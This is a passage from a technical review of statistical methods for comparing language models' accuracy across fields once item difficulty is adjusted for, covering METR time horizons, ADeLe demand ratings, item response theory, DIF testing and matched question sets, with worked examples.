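This rule excluded Video-MME, a set of questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. By extrapolation, a video would have to last more than 1,000 minutes for accuracy to fall below 50%. Video length is a poor substitute for working time, because people can skip through a video. But METR found a similarly weak relationship on CG-Bench, which records how much of each video is relevant to the question. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell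 by only 0.9 percentage points per doubling of the relevant footage, and the confidence interval included zero.

According to METR, length makes a task harder when it adds steps that a model can get wrong. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 60% of ten-step tasks and 36% of twenty-step tasks. A question about a long video may still take only a few steps.

Working time understates the difficulty of questions that test recall. A doctor can name the vitamin deficiency behind Wernicke's encephalopathy in seconds, but most lay people could not work it out in an hour, so working time misses nearly all of that item's difficulty. If one field's items mostly test recall and another's mostly test long reasoning, the recall items will look easy by working time, and a model's errors on them will look like a weakness in the first field.

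Working time can also stop predicting errors as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, it seemed to predict GPT-4 Turbo's errors fairly well but hardly predicted Gemini 2.5 Pro's. METR suggests faulty answer keys as one possible cause, since they mark correct answers wrong however quickly an expert can answer the question.

Even on METR's own software tasks, length leaves much of the difficulty unexplained. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Two fields with identical task lengths could therefore differ in raw scores only because one contains more of the tasks that a model always fails.

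Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to the logarithm of working time, rather than assuming a steady rise. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

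So a tenfold difference in horizons between fields can reflect a small or large difference in difficulty, depending on where it falls on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian propose checking whether a difficulty scale predicts success and whether equal distances on it correspond to equal differences in difficulty. Their curve describes software tasks, so it can't correct horizons in law or biology, where the flat stretch might be somewhere else or missing.

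### Newer comparisons across fields

The broadest test of working time uses tasks from ordinary jobs. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) drew more than 6,000 tasks with a text component from a US government database of occupations. Several of 41 models attempted each task, and experienced workers judged whether a manager would accept the result without edits. The success rate was 60% overall and ranged from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair, where the study left out purely physical work.

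Longer tasks were only slightly harder. The log-odds of success fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in working time, or about 0.08 per doubling, well under METR's cut-off of 0.25. The slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero in roughly half of the job families. Where it was clearly negative, the drop ranged from 0.14 to 0.39 per tenfold increase, so a correction fitted to one field would be wrong in another.

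With a slope this shallow, task length can explain little of the gap between fields. Legal tasks are 0.81 logits below repair tasks. At 0.27 logits per tenfold increase in length, legal tasks would have to take people about a thousand times as long as repair tasks to explain the whole gap. If METR's software slope of 0.6 logits per doubling applied, two and a half times as long would be enough. The size of the adjustment therefore depends almost entirely on the slope, and a researcher who borrows a slope from another field may find a gap or no gap depending on which field they choose.

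The slope may look flat partly because workers reported the times themselves, and errors in reported times make a slope look shallower than it is. Some of the gap between legal and repair work may also come from differences between the judges rather than the models. Workers with experience of each job judged the answers for that job, and legal workers may be harder to satisfy.

In computer use, AI agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer, but many short tasks are also hard for them. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) had two annotators time each task, and counted a task as hard if five models averaged less than 30% of the available credit. Of the tasks that take a person more than two hours, 76.3% were hard, compared with 44.4% of those that take under half an hour. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes the difficulty of the short tasks to the perception and interaction they require. This fits METR's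 finding of short horizons in computer use, and suggests that the weakness persisted in mid-2026.

Timing people is expensive, so *BRIDGE* (2026) predicts human working time from models' results, using a difficulty scale calibrated on tasks with known times. This may help estimate how long new tasks within a field take. But using it to compare fields is circular, as with other scales built on models' answers, because items in a field where models are weak would get long predicted working times.

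### Rating what an item demands

Working time reduces every kind of difficulty to one number, whereas Zhou and colleagues rate each kind separately. Their system, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026. Eleven of its 18 scales describe general skills such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension. Five describe knowledge of the natural sciences, the formal sciences (such as mathematics and computer science), the social sciences and humanities, the applied sciences, and everyday life. The other two are atypicality, or how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books, tests or online, and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the working time a competent person needs.

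The four academic knowledge scales follow the stages of schooling. Level 1 means knowledge from elementary school, level 2 from middle school, level 3 from high school, level 4 from an undergraduate degree, and level 5 from graduate study or beyond. To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample of the items, which came from 20 benchmarks, and then agreed on levels. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the scale.

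These categories are broader than the fields people usually want to compare. Medicine, law, education, business and most engineering all share the applied-science scale. Using one rubric for medical and legal items helps in matching them, but a model's ability profile gives a single figure for its knowledge of both fields.

### From ratings to an ability

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the items rated at least as high on that scale as on every other. For example, they drop a level 4 natural-science item from the natural-science curve if it also needs level 5 quantitative reasoning. They then compute the model's success rate at each level, fit a logistic curve to these rates, and read off the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

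In the earlier example of Llama-3.1-405B and natural science, this rule leaves only items at levels 2 to 5. The model answered fewer than 40% of the 699 level 5 items correctly, so it must have answered at least two thirds of the others correctly to reach 62% overall. Its ability of 4.3 means it has about an even chance of correctly answering items a little above undergraduate level, provided nothing else about them is harder.

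How the curve is fitted affects comparisons between fields. The fit includes an artificial data point, a success rate of zero at an imaginary level 20, which carries half of the total weight. This point has little effect if a model's success rate falls through 50% within the rated levels, but if the model still gets most level-5 items right, the level at which its curve crosses 50% depends heavily on the artificial point.

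ADeLe's published abilities are areas under the curve of success rate against rated level. The area equals the level at which the model succeeds 50% of the time only if the curve starts near 100%. Suppose a model's curves for two fields both cross 50% at level 4.3, with slopes of 0.6 and 0.3 logits per level. The areas are 4.4 and 5.1, so the model looks stronger in the field with the flatter curve. This may happen in ADeLe, because Zhou and colleagues report that success depends least on the rated level for knowledge of the social sciences and humanities.

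The 15 models in the preprint ranged from Babbage-002, which got 10% of items right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84%. Knowledge increased mainly with model size and was lower in "distilled" models, which developers train on a stronger model's outputs. Reasoning abilities depended more on whether the model worked through a problem step by step before answering. A small reasoning model may therefore be relatively strong in a field like mathematics and weak in one like history, while a large non-reasoning model may show the opposite pattern. Even after adjustment for difficulty, a gap between fields in one model may not hold for others.

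These models are old; the newest, o1 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, date from around the turn of 2025. A later analysis by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* (2026), used profiles of 21 models but still included none from the Claude family. Its best models exceeded level 5 on every scale. ADeLe has no items rated above 5, so these scores depend on how reliably the models solve items below their own level and on the assumed curve. The strongest models are now beyond the range in which the ratings help much in measuring differences between fields.

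### What the dominance rule leaves out

The rule for selecting items can count a failure against the wrong kind of knowledge. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives the example of an item at level 4 in formal science and level 3 in natural science. A model with an ability of 6 in formal science and 1 in natural science will probably fail the item because it lacks the natural science. But the rule counts the failure against the model's formal science and excludes the item from its natural science data.

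The rule also ignores how many demands an item makes at once. An item at level 5 in quantitative reasoning and 2 or lower on everything else counts the same on the reasoning scale as an item at level 5 on all 18 scales, though the second is almost certainly harder. If items in one field tend to combine many high demands, a model will look weaker there than in a field whose items usually have only a few. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how the demands correlate within their set of items.

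A regression on all 18 ratings would avoid discarding items and account for combinations of ratings. Zhou and colleagues tested the predictive power of such ratings with a machine-learning method that also used how hard each item is to guess. Given one item that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method assigned the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This fell to 75% for benchmarks left out of its training. The ratings therefore capture a good part of what makes items hard for models but miss more of it on unfamiliar kinds of test, and whatever they miss stays in the adjusted gap.

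Including the knowledge scales in a regression also makes fields harder to compare. Physics items rate high on natural science and low on the humanities, while history items do the reverse. If both scales enter separately, they nearly identify the field, leaving little for the field term to measure. A researcher can instead use one variable, the level of knowledge each item needs in its own field. This works only if level 4 in physics is as hard as level 4 in history.

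### Does level 4 mean the same everywhere?

Zhou and colleagues meant the levels to reflect how few people can solve an item. In a random group of 10^L people, the chance that at least one can solve an item at level L should be more than 95%. This implies that roughly 3 × 10^(−L) of people can solve it, or about 3 in 100 at level 2 and 3 in 10,000 at level 4. But GPT-4o assigned the levels from written rubrics, so the ratings may not match these intended shares.

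Romero and colleagues, whose estimates of success in the world's population came up earlier, tried to find out whether they do. They took items from the school tests PISA and TIMSS, the reasoning test ICAR, a short reasoning test in the UK Biobank health study, and ReliabilityBench. For each item, Romero and colleagues gave language models the question, the share of the original sample that answered it correctly and a description of that sample. The models then estimated p, the share of all living people who would succeed under similar conditions. The estimate converts to an empirical level:

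L = −log₁₀(p / √10)

If the ratings were perfectly calibrated, an item's empirical level would equal the level that GPT-4o-style rating assigns from the rubric. To test the calibration, the researchers selected the items on which each demand dominates and fitted a straight line to the average empirical level at each rated level. If the line's slope is m, each step up the rated scale divides the share of people who succeed by a base B = 10^m. The original design assumes B = 10 on every scale.

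The fitted bases ranged from about 1 to 32. The last column below follows from the slope and intercept of each fitted line:

| Scale | Fitted base | Implied share of people who can solve a level-4 item |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 31.95 | 1 in 90,000 |
| Attention and scan | 17.19 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Knowledge | 5.08 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | 1 in 70 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.74 | 1 in 27 |
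| Comprehension | 1.60 | 1 in 21 |

By these estimates, a person is about fifty times as likely to be able to solve a level-4 quantitative reasoning item as one that mainly needs level-4 knowledge. A model with an ability of 4 on both scales would therefore be much further ahead of most people in knowledge than in reasoning. If one field's items mostly test reasoning and another's mostly test knowledge, comparing the fields at the same rated level would mean comparing items that differ greatly in difficulty for people.

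The calibration cannot show whether natural science and the humanities differ, because Romero and colleagues pooled all five knowledge scales and fitted a single base of 5.08 to them. They also consider this base close enough to 10 to leave the knowledge scales unchanged. Over three levels, though, the share of people who succeed falls by a factor of 1,000 with a base of 10, compared with about 130 with a base of 5.08.

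### Can a language model stand in for the world's population?

All these figures depend on how well language models can extrapolate from one group of people to another. Romero and colleagues tested this by giving the models the success rates of a subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and having them predict the rates of the whole sample. A simple baseline is to use the subgroup's rates unchanged:

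| Test | Average error of the language models | Average error with unchanged rates | Correlation, language models | Correlation, unchanged rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0 to 4.3 points | 6.8 points | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS | 12.1 to 16.4 points | 12.9 points | 0.53 to 0.71 | 0.83 |

The models' adjustments reduced the error on ICAR, a test of abstract reasoning. They did not clearly help on TIMSS, which covers school mathematics and science and resembles academic fields more closely than ICAR does. On TIMSS, two of the five models had slightly smaller average errors than the baseline, but all five ranked the questions less accurately than the unchanged rates did.

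Estimating rates for all living people is harder than either check. In the validation, the subgroup was part of the sample that the models had to predict, and the true answer was known. Nobody has given these items to a random sample of the world's population, so the final estimates cannot be checked against a true rate. Agreement with human data also varied by language model. In the calibration on ReliabilityBench, GPT-4.1's results correlated with the human data at 0.77, compared with 0.22 to 0.28 for the four other models.

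The method is particularly weak across cultures. In an analysis of TIMSS by country, the correlation averaged about 0.59 for a group that included the United States, England and Australia, and about 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, Korea, Egypt and Indonesia. Most of the world's population lives outside the countries where the method worked best. This weakness could bias comparisons between fields if knowledge of history or law varies more between countries than knowledge of arithmetic, as seems likely.

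There is also a risk of circularity, because a language model that finds a field difficult may overestimate how difficult people find it. An adjustment based on that estimate would hide part of the model's own weakness. The validation on TIMSS and ICAR can't rule this out, because it covers no professional fields. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* judges the extrapolation to the whole world too fragile to use for now and instead compares models directly with the pupils who took TIMSS.

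Researchers could sometimes calibrate the knowledge scales separately using human test results instead of a language model. PISA and TIMSS test the same populations of pupils in more than one subject, so their success rates could show whether level 2 in mathematics is as hard for those pupils as level 2 in science. But these tests cover only school knowledge, while current models mostly make errors on items at graduate level or above, which few people have the training to answer in even one field.

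## Item response theory and what it can identify

Language models can attempt every item in every field, so their answers are the easiest data to use for a difficulty scale that covers both medicine and law. The usual tool is item response theory (IRT), which needs only a table of right and wrong answers. IRT works well for ranking items within a field and for ranking language models. But no scale built only on models' answers, including one built with IRT, can show whether a field's items are harder or all the models are weaker in that field.

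### The Rasch model and the two-parameter model

The Rasch model, the simplest in IRT, gives test-taker m an ability θ_m and item i a difficulty b_i, both in logits:

logit(P(correct)) = θ_m − b_i

A test-taker with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 2.

Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most probable. In the Rasch model, the best estimate of a test-taker's ability is the value at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. Suppose a test-taker gets two of three items right, and the items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. At an ability of 0.8, the chances of answering them correctly are 86%, 69% and 45%, which add up to 2.0, so the estimate is 0.8. The number of test-takers who solve an item determines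 its difficulty in the same way. A simple program can adjust abilities and difficulties in turn until all the expected and actual totals match.

Which items the test-taker got right doesn't affect the estimate. Someone who missed the easiest of the three and solved the hardest would also get 0.8.

The two-parameter model drops this restriction by giving each item a discrimination, a_i, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

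logit(P(correct)) = a_i × (θ_m − b_i)

If an item has a discrimination of 2, one extra logit of ability raises the log-odds of solving it by 2. An item with a discrimination near zero hardly separates strong test-takers from weak ones, sometimes because its answer key is wrong.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted this model to the answers of 102 language models on six benchmarks. They used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation method that also gives the uncertainty of each estimate. Their system, Fluid Benchmarking, then tests a new language model adaptively, as some computer-based exams test people. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the item most informative at that level. In sessions of 100 MMLU items, it picked an average of 0.01 mislabelled items per session, compared with 0.75 for random selection.

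### Equal accuracy, different difficulty

Two items can get different difficulty estimates even if the same share of test-takers solves each. *RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from 2,000 hard mathematics questions put to 35 language models. Two of the questions each had 13 correct answers, an accuracy of 37.14%, but their estimated difficulties were 0.599 and 0.778. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to which models solved each question. Four models that they class as high-ability, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved the first question and failed the second, so the first got the lower difficulty estimate.

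The two-parameter model can produce this effect. Suppose half the test-takers have an ability of −1 and half an ability of +1:

| | Weaker half correct | Stronger half correct | All correct | Discrimination | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 4% | 70% | 37% | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Item 2 | 26% | 48% | 37% | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Difficulty is the ability at which the chance of success is one half. The stronger test-takers are above that level on item 1 and just below it on item 2, where the curve rises so slowly that reaching one half takes an ability of 1.2. For items that most test-takers solve, the order reverses, and the item that separates the halves more sharply has the higher difficulty. If the weaker and stronger halves scored 30% and 96% on one such item and 52% and 74% on another, the difficulties would be −0.6 and −1.2.

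But Li and colleagues fitted a Rasch model, in which a question's estimated difficulty depends only on how many test-takers solve it, so if the same 35 models answer both questions and 13 solve each, the two difficulties should be equal. The difference probably comes from 400 simulated test-takers that they added to stabilize the estimates. Half answered each question at the real models' success rate, and a neural network trained on the real answers generated the other half. With 400 simulated answers per question, random variation gives the difference between two such difficulties a standard error of roughly 0.14 logits, so a difference of 0.18 could easily be due to chance.

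### Why models' answers cannot separate hard fields from weak models

To compare fields, the Rasch model needs a term for how good each language model is in each field. Call this field effect u_mf, for model m in field f:

logit(P(correct)) = θ_m + u_mf − b_i

Now add a constant c to every model's field effect in law, and add the same c to the difficulty of every legal item:

θ_m + (u_mf + c) − (b_i + c) = θ_m + u_mf − b_i

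The constant c cancels, so every predicted probability stays the same. Statisticians say that data identify a quantity if only one value of it fits the data. Every value of c fits equally well, so the answers don't identify the difficulty of legal items relative to those in other fields.

A small example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose that all items within a field are equally hard, and that model X gets 88% right in field A and 73% in field B, while model Y gets 73% and 27%. In logits, X scores 2 and 1, and Y scores 1 and −1. Each model's adjusted gap, counted as positive if the model is weaker in B, depends on what one assumes about B's items:

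| Assumption about B's items | Adjusted gap of X | Adjusted gap of Y |
|---|---|---|
| As hard as A's | 1 | 2 |
| 1 logit harder than A's | 0 | 1 |
| 2 logits harder than A's | −1 | 0 |

All three rows fit the answers perfectly. Both models are weaker in B in the first row, and neither is in the last. The rows match only in that Y's gap is one logit larger than X's. Testing thousands more models would not show which row is right, because each model would add its own unknown gap, and the same constant could still be added to every gap without changing the fit.

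Comparing models' gaps could still show, for instance, that performance drops more in law for one company's models than for another's. But if poor human feedback weakened every company's models in law to the same degree, their answers would look the same as if legal items were harder.

IRT software still returns a difficulty for every item because it fixes the constant by convention. One common convention sets the mean difficulty to zero. Fitting each field separately this way forces the two sets of items to be equally hard on average, so the adjusted gaps in the first row of the table are just the raw gaps in logits. Another convention sets the mean ability to zero in each field, which makes the average model equally good in both fields. In the example, X would then be half a logit stronger in B and Y half a logit weaker. Fitting both fields together with a single ability per model has much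 the same effect, since any weakness that the models share in B counts as difficulty of B's items.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* fitted a separate Rasch model to each of six benchmarks, using answers from 4,354 to 5,870 language models per benchmark. This works for sorting each benchmark's items from easy to hard, which was the paper's purpose, but the six difficulty scales can't be compared with each other.

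Hofmann and colleagues first fitted a single ability scale to all six benchmarks, then fitted each benchmark separately. The single scale hid a decline in one model, Amber-6.7B, which got worse during training at TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its estimated ability on the single scale rose. The single-scale fit had given most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend.

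The two-parameter model identifies even less. If each field has its own abilities, a researcher can double all the abilities and difficulties in B, halve the discriminations there, and get the same predictions. The unit of ability in B is therefore also arbitrary, and even the claim that Y's gap is one logit larger than X's needs a further assumption to fix it.

### Adding human test-takers

If people answer the same items as the models, difficulty drops out of the comparison. Suppose a group of people, h, has an ability θ_h and its own field effects u_hf, and that each item is as hard for them as for the model. On any item in field f, the model's logit minus the people's logit is

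lead in f = (θ_m + u_mf) − (θ_h + u_hf)

The item's difficulty appeared in both logits and has cancelled. *The Masked Advantage* relies on a similar cancellation between languages, but fields share no items, so comparing them takes a second subtraction:

lead in A − lead in B = (u_mA − u_mB) − (u_hA − u_hB)

The arbitrary constant also cancels, because it now enters both the model's and the people's field effects. So the data identify this double difference, which is how much further ahead of people the model is in one field than in the other.

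Suppose the people in the example get 50% right in A and 18% in B, which is 0 and −1.5 logits. Model X scores 2 logits in A and 1 in B, so it leads them by 2.0 logits in A and 2.5 in B. Its lead over people is larger in B even though its accuracy is 15 percentage points lower there.

This could mean that X is unusually good at B, or that these people are unusually bad at it. A researcher who calls the half logit X's own adjusted gap has to assume that the people are equally able in both fields. Wallin and Huang (2026) make the same point about pairs of items in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of statistical methods for comparing groups on test items. A non-zero double difference shows that two items behave differently relative to each other in the two groups, but it doesn't show which item is responsible.

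The double difference also requires comparable people in both fields. IRT doesn't solve this doctors and lawyers problem, because it can link two groups of people only through items that both have answered, or through people who have answered items in both fields.

Difficulty cancels only if it affects models and people equally. Suppose B's items are two logits harder than A's for people, but the model drops only half a logit for each logit of human difficulty. People then drop by two logits in B and the model by one, so the model's lead grows by one logit even if it is no better at B. Researchers can check for this within each field by measuring how fast the model's errors rise with human difficulty, provided the items vary enough in difficulty.

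Unequal slopes can also arise when researchers summarise people's answers as group success rates. These rates average over strong and weak members, which shrinks the differences between items. If people's abilities have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, two items that are 2 logits apart for every individual will be only about 1.5 logits apart in the group's success rates. A single language model has no such spread in ability. Estimating each person's ability separately avoids the shrinkage but requires their individual answers. Too little spread can also be a problem when language models stand in for students. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, if the simulated students are too alike, the estimated difficulties cover a narrower range than they do for real students.

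The same 2026 paper describes a case in which difficulty estimates from simulated students had a typical error of 1.90, on items whose true difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2.

Finally, answers must be independent of each other once ability and difficulty are accounted for. If ten medical items concern the same patient, a model that misreads the case notes may fail all ten for that one reason. Treating the ten failures as independent makes the estimated gap look more certain than it is. If people rarely misread the notes, the mistake also looks like a general weakness in medicine.

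### Testing single items

A double difference between fields is an average, so a few odd items may account for it. Exam designers look for such items by testing for differential item functioning (DIF), where an item is harder for one group than for another of equal overall ability. They usually compare groups such as boys and girls, but the groups can also be people and language models.

The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts test-takers by total score and compares the groups at each level. Here are invented results for one item, with 100 people and 100 models:

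| Total score | People right | People wrong | Models right | Models wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 2.25 |
| High | 40 | 10 | 50 | 25 | 2.00 |

The odds ratio at each level is the people's odds of a right answer divided by the models' odds. The method combines the levels, where N is the number of test-takers at each:

combined odds ratio = Σ(people right × models wrong / N) / Σ(people wrong × models right / N)

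This gives an odds ratio of 14 / 6.67 = 2.1, so the item is about 0.74 logits harder for models than for people with similar total scores. Ignoring total scores would give an odds ratio of 1.56, because three quarters of the models are high scorers, compared with half of the people.

Logistic regression does the same job without sorting test-takers into levels. With S for the total score and G equal to 1 for models and 0 for people, it fits

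logit(P(correct)) = α₀ + α₁·S + α₂·G + α₃·S·G

If α₃ is zero, the item is easier for models than for people by α₂ at every score, which psychologists call uniform DIF. Otherwise, the difference changes with the score.

Both methods need many test-takers in each group. A single language model that answers each item once provides too little data to test items individually, so a study of one model can only test sets of items, such as all those with figures. Detecting DIF also does not identify its cause. Wallin and Huang list wording, translation, familiarity with an item's context and the need for a secondary skill among the possible sources.

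### Anchors when a whole field may be shifted

Both methods treat a person and a model with the same total score as equally able. This is fair only if the items that make up the score are, on the whole, equally hard for people and models. To put both groups on one scale, researchers use anchor items, which they assume are equally hard for both.

In an example from Wallin and Huang, three of five items are equally hard for two groups, and the fourth and fifth are easier for the second group by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. If a researcher wrongly takes the fifth item as the anchor, its difference is set to zero, and the second group's estimated average ability rises by 0.8 logits to compensate. The first three items then look 0.8 logits harder for that group and the fourth looks 0.2 logits harder, but the predicted answers are exactly the same.

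The same thing happens on a larger scale when the items come from two fields. Suppose models are one logit worse than people on every item in B, relative to A, and the test has equal numbers of similar items from each field. The apparent DIF depends on the score that the researcher uses for matching:

| Matching score | A's items for models | B's items for models |
|---|---|---|
| Items in A only | No difference | 1 logit harder |
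| Items in B only | 1 logit easier | No difference |
| All items | About 0.5 logits easier | About 0.5 logits harder |

The difference between the fields is one logit in every row. This double difference can be estimated without anchors, but claiming that models are weak in B rather than strong in A requires them.

Researchers often choose anchors from the data, for example by testing every item, dropping those that show DIF, recomputing the score and repeating until nothing changes. This procedure is circular because the test for each item depends on the items still in the score. It can end with anchors that all share the same shift.

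Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, offer a more principled rule that needs no anchors chosen in advance. They show that in a standard two-group model with at least three items and very large samples, the answers determine everything except a constant shift like the one above. They then choose the shift that minimizes the sum of the absolute DIF effects. In the Rasch case, this sets the median DIF effect to zero and gives the right result whenever more than half the items are free of DIF.

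That condition is reasonable for a school exam with a few faulty questions, but it can fail badly when comparing fields. Suppose models are one logit worse on every item in field B than in field A. If a test has 60 items from A and 40 from B, the median item is in A, and the method correctly attributes the difference to B. With 40 items from A and 60 from B, the median item is in B, so the method treats B as normal and all 40 items in A as unusually easy for models. The result therefore depends on how many items the researcher included from each field. With 50 items from each, every shift between zero and one logit satisfies the rule equally well.

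Wallin and Huang list widespread DIF, especially when it is mostly in one direction, as an unsolved problem for methods without known anchors. Widespread DIF is a realistic worry even when the field stays the same, since *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) finds it in about a third to a half of the items it tested in translation.

To compare fields, a researcher would have to choose anchors using information other than the answers. They might use general reasoning items that belong to neither field, but would have to argue that these items are equally hard for people and models of the same overall ability. If that argument is doubtful, reporting results for several choices of anchor at least shows which conclusions depend on the choice.

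### Models with more than one ability

So far each test-taker has had one general ability plus an adjustment for each field. But models and people may differ in skills that many fields use. Suppose models know more facts than people but reason less well, and that the two groups have the same total scores. Factual items will then look too easy for models and reasoning items too hard, though no item is flawed. If field A's items are mostly factual and field B's mostly need reasoning, the double difference will show models weaker in B. This gap would come from the difference between recall and reasoning, and it might vanish if both fields had the same mix of items.

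Multidimensional IRT assumes that each test-taker has several abilities and that items depend on them to different degrees. It needs data in which those abilities vary separately. Hofmann and colleagues tried versions with two to five abilities within each benchmark and found no consistent improvement in fit over a model with a single ability.

A different approach is the latent space item response model (LSIRM), which places test-takers and items on a map. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, applied it to 1,348 language models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of mainly reasoning tasks. It subtracts the distance on the map between model and item from the Rasch formula:

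logit(P(correct)) = θ_m − b_i − distance(m, i)

A model does better than its general ability suggests on items close to it, and worse on items far away. Two models with the same overall accuracy can therefore get quite different items right. One version of Phi-3-mini and a distilled DeepSeek model differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but exactly one of them was right on 2,158 items. General ability and item difficulty don't explain why the Phi model scored 92.0% on questions about adjective order, against 56.0% for the DeepSeek model, but 21.6% on geometric shapes, against 55.6%.

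Some of these patterns are unrelated to subject matter. On a task called Web of Lies, the model BgGPT got all 122 items with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 items with the answer "No" wrong. If the correct answers were mostly "Yes" in one field and mostly "No" in another, BgGPT's accuracy would differ greatly between the fields, regardless of its knowledge of either.

Luo and colleagues estimated how much such tendencies raise or lower each model's score. Removing this effect moved the Phi model from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th. The new ranking is not necessarily right, since in a separate test on 18 models, a similar correction for answer labels made the ranking agree less well with one based on the full text of the options. For comparing two fields, it is simpler to balance the keyed answers and use the same answer format in both.

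The map has the same basic limit, because it shows only which models do relatively well on which items. If every model were weak in law, LSIRM could represent this by making legal items harder or by placing them far from all the models. The two descriptions give similar predictions, and the choice between them depends partly on the penalties that keep the fitted values from growing too large.

### Changing the pool of models

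Difficulties estimated from models' answers also depend on which models are in the pool. Suppose mathematics and history items are equally hard for a pool of general-purpose models. A researcher then adds an equal number of models with extra training in mathematics, each two logits better at mathematics but no better at history. If the analysis gives each model a single ability, the mathematics items now appear about one logit easier than the history items. A general-purpose model then appears about one logit weaker in mathematics than in history, even though its answers haven't changed.

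Studies use quite different pools of models. Hofmann and colleagues excluded fine-tuned and merged models because clusters of near-identical models could skew the fit. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* included every model with results on a public leaderboard.

Within a single field, changing the pool of models may matter little. When Li and colleagues added five models to their original 35, the order of the 2,000 mathematics questions hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 1.00 after rounding. Difficulties estimated from the 11 Qwen models alone were less reliable and correlated poorly with accuracy in the full pool. The difficulty scores in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* also applied to newer models outside the pool, whose accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of items to the hardest. But these checks concern only the order of items within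 a benchmark, which would stay the same if a new pool made every mathematics item one logit easier.

The pool of models also limits how high a difficulty the fit can measure. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items which none of their 102 models solved all get effectively the same maximum difficulty, however much they differ. When a stronger model starts to solve some of these items, the fitted difficulties can't predict which ones it is more likely to get wrong. If one field has many such items and another has few, a comparison of the strongest models depends on difficulties that nobody has measured. The fit then needs new answers from models that can solve some of these items.

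## Matched question sets

Once items in two fields have difficulty scores on one scale, a researcher can match items across the fields by score and compare the model's errors within the pairs. Matching doesn't require an assumption about how steeply errors rise with difficulty, and readers can inspect the pairs to judge whether the items seem comparable. But matching can't correct a faulty scale, such as one based on human accuracy when different groups of people answered each field's questions.

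### Building the pairs

The difficulty scale should leave out the answers of the model under test. Otherwise, the items that model got wrong look harder just because it got them wrong, and matching hides part of the gap between fields. Ravikiran and Vohra avoid this by scoring each item's difficulty separately for every model they test, using only the other models' accuracy.

The researcher then sets a tolerance, which is the largest difference in difficulty allowed within a pair. Suppose fields A and B have 200 items each and the tolerance is 0.2 logits. A program pairs each item in B with the closest unused item in A, or drops it if none lies within 0.2 logits. If this produces 90 pairs, the model's answers might look like this:

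| | B item right | B item wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A item right | 50 pairs | 20 pairs |
| A item wrong | 8 pairs | 12 pairs |

The model gets 20 of the A items and 32 of the B items wrong, so its error rates are 22% and 36%, a gap of 13 percentage points. The estimate of the gap in logits uses only the pairs in which the model gets one item right and the other wrong. It gets only the A item right in 20 pairs and only the B item right in 8. In the Rasch model, if both items in each pair are equally hard, the ratio 20/8 estimates how many times higher the model's odds of success are in A. The estimated gap is therefore ln(20/8), or about 0.9 logits.

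To estimate the uncertainty, the researcher repeatedly draws 90 pairs at random, with replacement, from the original 90 and recalculates the gap each time. Over several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the gaps run from about 2 to 24 points. Pairs that share material, such as one patient's case notes, should stay together in each draw.

Questions matched within the tolerance can still differ in difficulty on average. If field B is harder, its question will tend to be the harder one in each pair, so the researcher should also check the average difference within pairs. Sorting questions into wide bands of difficulty has the same weakness.

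Another option is to match whole question sets. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to the arithmetic benchmark GSM8k. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.36 problems from the new set and 4.07 from the old one. Only 14 people took the test, and their scores had a standard deviation of about one problem, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of half a problem. The test was possible because both sets cover school arithmetic, which the same people can attempt.

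### Items without a partner

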